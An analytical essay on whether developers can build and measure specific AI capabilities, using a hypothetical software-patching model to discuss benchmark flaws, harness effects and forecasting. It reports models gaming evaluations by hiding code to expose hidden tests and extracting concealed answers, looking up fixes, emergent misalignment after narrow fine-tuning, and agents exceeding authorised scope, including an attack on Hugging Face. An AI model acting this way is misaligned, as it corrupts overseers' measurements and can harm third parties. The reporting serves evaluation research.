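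Astra's release also shows how a developer can restrict the use of an ability it has not kept out of a model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. On a set of prompts designed to get around such refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring systems provide further protection. These measures may make the release safe, but they would not satisfy the patching customer, whose specification rules out the ability itself.

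### Narrow lessons that spread

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated matters. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power and society. They called this emergent misalignment. These models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply stopped them from refusing.

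Later researchers produced the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one of the network's tables of weights by adding the product of two lists of numbers. Since such a small change is enough, fine-tuning probably strengthens a general tendency the models already had, rather than teaching them the behaviour from scratch.

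If so, the developer would need a way to teach the narrow lesson without strengthening the tendency. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task just as well while behaving better elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues instead looked for forms of fine-tuning that avoid the broad change by adding a penalty to the training objective, based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Together, these studies suggest that a narrow solution can exist even though ordinary fine-tuning tends to miss it.

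The side effects may also be partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and from this could predict how well the models' answers to particular questions would hold up afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions, which helps explain why the training also affected the models' answers to the test questions.

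Emergent misalignment concerns what a model tends to do, so it is not evidence that narrow training creates new abilities, but it still matters to a developer who wants to change one thing at a time. The patching team's data also contain insecure code, though only as something to repair. If the team added examples of attacks to improve the model's understanding of flaws, it would have to check the model's behaviour well outside software.

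### Systems that do only one thing

Many successful AI systems have no unwanted general abilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is extremely useful to biologists, but it cannot write a computer program or answer a question about Roman history. The chess models that Shen and colleagues trained are another example.

These systems are strong evidence that high ability in one field doesn't always require general ability. Testers can also be sure that they lack certain other abilities, which is rarely possible with a language model. AlphaFold's output is a set of positions in space, so no prompt will make it produce a working attack on a web browser.

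But their developers had tasks they could describe without ordinary language, and enough suitable training examples. Many jobs that customers want language models to do are not like this. The patching model has to read a report written in English, understand what the program is supposed to do and write code. An attack is also code, so limiting the model's output to code would not rule out attacks the way AlphaFold's output format does.

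Training a system on one subject keeps out abilities from other subjects, but it does not separate the good and bad uses of the same knowledge. A protein-structure predictor, for example, can predict a protein's shape without data on whether the protein is a medicine or a poison.

How far developers can extend this approach depends partly on what makes general models capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is mostly a large collection of separate circuits, developers should in principle be able to transfer the relevant ones into a small specialist that performs just as well. An equally capable specialist may be much harder to build if the general model relies on a single general problem-solving method. Their experiments gave mixed evidence, since the penalty separated the parity skills but they found no distinct set of neurons for Python when pruning.

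An AI model specialized in patching software would be useful even if it lacked only the knowledge irrelevant to patching, because it would be cheaper to run and have fewer abilities to test. Its developer could reasonably promise that it knows no dangerous biology, but not that it cannot write software attacks.

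## When a target score is reached, has the wanted ability been obtained?

The hypothetical patching model scored 92% when its customer had asked for 90%, but the score only measures how many patches passed an automatic check. The customer wants patches that protect each flaw against any attack, not just the known one, and code that other programmers can maintain. Nobody can test for that in seconds, so the developer trained the model using a substitute test.

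Suppose the model writes a good patch with probability $q$. The check wrongly rejects a good patch with probability $f$ and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability $g$. The measured score is then

$$S = q(1-f) + (1-q)g$$

If the tests fail 2% of good patches and pass 50% of bad ones, a score of 92% means that only 87.5% of the patches are good, so the model can reach the target score without having the wanted ability. Training can widen this gap because it rewards bad patches that pass as much as good ones, which increases the share of bad patches that pass. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

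### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to measure AI models' progress in software engineering. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the bug was repaired. Hidden tests from the human programmers' repair then check the model's fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and had three engineers review every candidate task to weed out bad tests.

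Many bad tests remained in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that had not been requested, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

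One task, for example, asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that the diagrams show the types programmers have written into their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

If no honest attempt could pass those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the full set. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A score much above 84% would be better evidence that a model had seen the answers than that it had become a better programmer. Some models already showed signs of having seen them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which software version had introduced a setting the tests required. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only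 a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Over eight months, frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

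These figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests that accept an incomplete repair can account for some of these. That was the label the engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. On the others, the model presumably guessed or already knew what the hidden tests required.

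Models could also look the answers up. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is still three times the early models' 23.3%, so much of the rise probably reflects better programming. But a model could still use repairs it memorised in training, and nobody has separated the effect of memorisation from that of better programming.

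### The same model under two sets of conditions

A test can be free of errors and still measure something narrower than the ability its name suggests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. A language model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each screen, sends its moves to the game and determines what it can remember.

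*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. The table shows some of the scores from September 2026, by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

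| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With better memory and no reasoning effort at all, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum effort and the poorer memory. It was cheaper as well: the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. (The Standard column contains an oddity, since no reasoning beat low reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.)

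Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the official harness for throwing away the model's private reasoning after each action, which forced the model to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

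ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it puts every company's model under the same conditions, and that a truly general intelligence should cope with them. Both positions are reasonable, because the right score to use depends on the question. If capability means what a model can do when well equipped, 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's. For comparing Astra with an earlier model, the Standard figures are the right ones. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had itself compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

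Even a score of 99.9% applies only to a narrow kind of task. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. More practically, if the developer measured a 92% pass rate in its own harness, the patching customer may get a quite different rate in another. A specification therefore has to name the harness as well as the score.

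### Success by unintended means

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's skill at software tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its test set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model the organisation had tested with the same kind of harness. In some cases, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

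The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is scored can make a large difference to a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten of the longest tasks, solves three legitimately, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester drops those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the 60% rate is above one half, so only that scoring rule would place the time horizon beyond tasks of that length. When the set has few long tasks, a handful of attempts can change the result.

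No way of scoring these attempts is clearly right, because an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model delivers what a customer asked for, but may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a hole in the testing system, which is a real ability but not the one the test was meant to measure. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Because the measurement had failed, it relied on a forecast instead, concluding from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

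METR believes that the cheating rate also depends on the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness. The patching developer should therefore check whether a model that passes 92% of the tests has repaired the flaws or has, for example, found the file where the tester keeps the known attacks.

### From exam questions to open problems

The three problems above concern whether a score is accurate for the test's own tasks. A customer usually also wants to know whether the ability extends to other tasks. Mathematics provides the clearest comparison, because models went from failing the hardest exam to passing it in just over a year.

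Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of original problems with known answers, the hardest of which would take a specialist days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) gives 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

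The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed another seven. These faulty problems explain little of the rise, though. Even if the early models scored nothing on all 19, a score of 5% on the full 50 would be only about 8% on the other 31.

There is evidence against leaked answers, though they are a more natural suspicion because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, earlier in the rise, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had kept from it, the reverse of what leakage would produce. Fable 5's score is also evidence against leakage, since Anthropic has no such access.

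Although the models had mastered very hard mathematics by this measure, in the same month Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems on another test, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the test, a set of questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

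This fixed protocol addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. Epoch also ran less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across these and the original run, Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

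The drop from 97.6% to 3% does not prove that exam skill failed to transfer. Professional mathematicians had failed to solve the Erdős problems for decades, and a model that finds the right argument can still run out of money translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled one famous Erdős question in May 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

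The following weeks made the pessimistic reading even less plausible. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. If each family solves roughly one problem, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of Epoch's 68 problems by 29 October, and credits the OpenAI release with many of them. The solvers used different models, methods and budgets, so the 17 are not a benchmark score. By December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) was calling frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

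The gains quickly extended beyond the exam, but the exam score could not be used to predict how far. A developer who had promised in September to solve a tenth of the problems on Bloom's list could not have told from a score of 97.6% whether that promise would be easy to keep or far out of reach.

Passing a proof checker also doesn't show that a proof contains new ideas. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced ten results on long-open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting drew on recent work by other mathematicians without properly citing it, and OpenAI changed its claim about how little earlier progress there had been. The checker is enough for a customer who only wants correct theorems, but one who wants original mathematics has to ask experts in the field.

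### From code to finished work

The gap between score and ability is easier to see when an automatic check covers only part of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are what one would expect if training works best on tasks that a program can check.

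MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a similar gap among programmers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The first gap can arise even if the extra code is good. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. Design, review and coordination still take 64 hours, so the total falls to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 hours, and releases rise by 30%. The downloads are harder to explain. Either users have limited attention, or many of the additional releases were not things people wanted.

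For the patching customer, the equivalent of a release would be a patch that a project's maintainers accept. Tom Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders had passed. If that held for the patching model, maintainers would accept only about half of the repairs that passed automatic grading.

### Practice without a scoreboard

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds a general argument on such cases. His target is the belief that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they will soon surpass people at everything, without leaving the data centre. He replies in four steps:

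1. Models become good at what they can practise. One supplier of training exercises describes an engineer spending a week on a single observed failure.
2. For most jobs, no practice data exist. The internet is full of code, which is the work itself, but for closing an investment deal or negotiating with a militia it offers only descriptions and advice.
3. Learning more from less data doesn't help when the relevant data amount to zero.
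4. Simulation doesn't help either. A system that lacks an ability can't tell whether its simulated test measures that ability, and what customers or voters will prefer is unknown until they choose.

Reed concludes that an isolated system would improve on its own tests and only appear to be approaching superintelligence. In his view, broad ability would require companies to deploy models in the economy and learn from the results. He describes his claims as bombastic and calls the one about missing data partly a guess.

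The best reply is that models may learn to learn. A system that picks up new tasks quickly would not need practice data for each one in advance. Reed anticipates this reply and argues that nobody can develop or judge such a learner without a varied supply of real problems. But he wrote in May 2026, and later results count against the first step of his argument. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in games it had never seen. The Erdős problems had no published solutions to practise on, though models had certainly practised on similar problems.

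Reed's fourth step is stronger. You can tell exactly and immediately whether a player has completed a game level or Lean has accepted a proof, unlike whether a negotiation or a research programme has succeeded. The recent successes therefore show that ability spreads to new problems wherever a reliable check exists, but they are much weaker evidence about work where people disagree over what counts as success. This conclusion is weaker than Reed's, but it still matters for a specification. The patching developer can build a check for whether an attack works, but it has to send maintainers some patches to find out whether they will want them.

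### An able model that OpenAI held back

A model can have the wanted ability, as shown by a sound test on the right tasks, and still be unfit for release. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, had done so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

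That seemed to meet the target. Later the same month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The reported problem was that the newer model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, not that it lacked capability.

A score of zero on a test modelled on one incident therefore did not guarantee the next version's behaviour, just as a score of 92% on old flaws does not guarantee that a model will repair a new one. The patching specification has no requirement for what the model does when it cannot repair a flaw. A model could meet the whole specification and still, when working on one of the remaining 8% of flaws, break into the maintainers' servers to find out how they would have fixed it.

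## How well have dated forecasts and announced targets for AI held up?

The patching specification has a delivery date of 1 March 2028, so a developer who accepts it needs to forecast how much models will improve by then. The developer could extrapolate from the trend in past models, ask experts, or look at what AI companies have promised and how often they delivered.

### Extending a trend

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before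 answering.

The faster rate has since predicted new scores very well. The best model of December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1. Adding 15 points a year gives 162.5 for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Epoch AI puts that model at 162.5. The older rate would have failed badly. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April 2024 and adding 8 points a year gives 144.9 for the same day, which is too low by more than a year of progress at the new pace. (Both calculations use Epoch's later estimates of the old scores, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers.)

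Models without this kind of reasoning stayed on the old trend, improving by about 6 points a year, but they were no longer the best models. A forecaster could have correctly predicted progress with the existing method without anticipating the new one.

Forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depend heavily on the slope of the trend. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published new estimates based on more tasks in January 2026. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ days, it grows by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ in a year.

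| Data behind the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, in the 2025 paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

Two forecasters could agree that progress is exponential and still differ by a factor of 5 after one year and about 25 after two. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

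The faster rate did better over the following months. In January, the best model on METR's list was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 283 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. By then, the time horizon would have reached 14 hours if it doubled every 207 days, or 48 hours if it doubled every 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

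That result favors the steeper line, but the comparison is rough. The figure for Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had changed its tasks again by the time it measured Astra. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the new data, which would mean tenfold growth in a year instead of 17-fold.

METR also calculates an 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, which is useful to customers who need reliable work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon rose from 5.9 to 12 hours between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released two months apart, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The margins of error are wide, so the 80% horizon may have grown more than that.

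Suppose a typical flaw takes a skilled programmer four hours to repair, and the patching customer would accept a pass rate of 80%. Starting from 70 minutes, the 80% horizon would reach four hours in about five months if it doubled every 89 days, or in a year if it doubled every 207 days. But the customer wants a 90% pass rate, and neither list gives a figure for that.

Extrapolation can also greatly underestimate progress. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks that models could do without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set.

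### What the trend lines leave out

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Going from 150 to 155 on Epoch's index may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 155 to 160, so a steady line on a graph may not mean steady improvement in ability. Epoch's forecast record is therefore good evidence that its index is predictable, but weaker evidence that improvements customers would notice are predictable.

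The highest-scoring AI models have fallen short on some ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, although the six included the top two models on its index.

METR found a similar gap in the same month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new measurements, which also covered tasks that call for judgement. The trend in task length had continued, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful.

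The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend lines are badly misleading about real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI to show that the length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have under METR's trend.

He is right that the level is much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Similar models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that would take a person 40 hours. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, while a researcher's request may depend on an undocumented system or a colleague's half-finished code.

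Progress on real work may not be slow. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice that long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as in METR's 2025 paper. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

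The rate of improvement may be changing again. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. METR also warns that the index behind the estimate favours tasks that are easy to check.

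Outsiders can't confirm this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the graph includes models Anthropic has not released.

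### Asking experts

People's forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others, even though people can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a promising new method or a benchmark with faulty questions.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
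| Accuracy on deliberately distorted images by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | 33% |

The first three forecasts come from a project that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began in 2021. He paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark results over the next four years. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva reached it in 2022.

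For Minerva, Google trained a large language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Each method was public or about to be, but a forecaster had to guess that somebody would soon combine them and that the gains would add up. Progress on distorted images was slower than the forecasters expected, so they were not too cautious about everything.

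The LiveCodeBench forecast came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The panel predicted less than half the score that models reached. However, the benchmark consists of programming contest problems whose solutions a computer can check, and reinforcement learning helps most with problems of this kind. A panel that greatly underestimates progress on them could still be right about work that is harder to check.

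AI 2027's forecast of an 85% score on SWE-bench was too optimistic. The scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. OpenAI later found faulty tests in SWE-bench, and with those tests even a perfect programmer would probably have scored slightly below 85%.

The AI 2027 project graded its own predictions in February 2026. For its quantitative predictions, it estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, although most of its other predictions were on schedule. After METR published its study of Anthropic, thezvi concluded that AI's speedup of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that AI 2027 had greatly overestimated what agents could do in real work.

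These verdicts are compatible because they cover different parts of the scenario. Agents could speed up research by doing many small jobs quickly, even if they can't yet complete the long jobs that AI 2027 predicted they would. But since some of the scenario's predictions came true and others failed, the overall verdict depends heavily on how the grader weights them.

METR's result surprised even well-informed researchers. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Earlier in the year, by contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist had called AI progress surprisingly slow, according to The Decoder. But GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April, scored about a point above Epoch's trend.

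Forecasts of general AI have often slipped. In March 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in about two years. By July 2026, their median date was August 2028, still about two years away. To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass a text-only Turing test and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with limited practice. Some of the delay may therefore reflect a lack of interest in building or testing such a system. The forecast date for a more demanding version of general AI stayed around 2032.

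The 2023 Second Thoughts essay *The AI Progress Paradox* explains why such dates can slip even as the technology improves. Developers discover some problems only as they solve easier ones. Self-driving cars had to stay in their lane before they could travel far enough to meet emergency crews, wet concrete or people who put traffic cones on their bonnets. By 2023, the cars were years behind schedule, although they had driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel.

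The essay also shows the risk of applying this lesson to every problem. It leaned towards an estimate of decades for human-level AI and doubted that scaling language models would lead to large-scale creative work. Since then, models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The explanation fits self-driving cars well, but forecasters can't use it to identify in advance which problems still have hidden parts.

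### OpenAI's research intern

Companies have information that outside forecasters lack, such as what their unreleased models can do, and they can move staff and computing power towards a goal. The clearest recent target is OpenAI's "automated research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it in October 2025 with a deadline of September 2026. He also set a deadline of March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher.

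On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take an experienced researcher a few days. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference later that month.

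Announcing a date eleven months ahead was risky. The agents had clearly become more useful, and by August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

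OpenAI's success rates are more informative, but they don't show whether it met the target. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The target's definition allows human direction, so these interventions are consistent with it. But the definition also includes tasks lasting a few days, several times longer than these, and sets no minimum success rate.

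Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. This doesn't show that OpenAI's claim is false, but outsiders had no agreed test that could have disproved it.

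The November follow-up reported that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers told the company that agents lacked judgement about research, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work which looked finished could need substantial correction. An intern with these strengths would be valuable, but its supervisor would have to choose its tasks carefully.

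### From intern to researcher

The March 2028 target is harder because research depends on choosing good ideas as well as carrying them out. The researchers OpenAI interviewed about pretraining credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), another thought he was still better than Codex at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

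The trend lines don't settle the matter either. If models could handle 40-hour tasks in September 2026, by March 2028 they would handle tasks of about 32 working weeks at METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about six working weeks at the 207-day doubling time. Either could support useful research, but both figures are for tasks with a clear goal, and METR's judgement tests suggest that setting the goal is a separate problem.

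OpenAI describes the planned researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Compared with the patching specification, this target has a precise date but no fixed set of tasks, success rate or cost. In March 2028, people could therefore disagree about whether the company's system is an automated researcher or a very good assistant.

### Plans that companies dropped

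Some announced models have never been released. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of three related models, while it was still in training. Meta released the two smaller models that month but never released Behemoth. A year later, it replaced the Llama series at the frontier with a new model, Muse Spark.

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 but shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch's list of models for January through July 2026 includes Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 Beta and Grok 4.5, but not Grok 5.

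These cases show that release dates are unreliable, but they are harder to use as evidence about whether developers can engineer specific abilities. A company may drop a model because it lacks the intended ability, because it costs too much to run, because a newer model has surpassed it or, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it behaves badly. Any of these can cause a missed release date, but only the first shows that the developer couldn't produce the intended ability.

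### Who chooses the targets?

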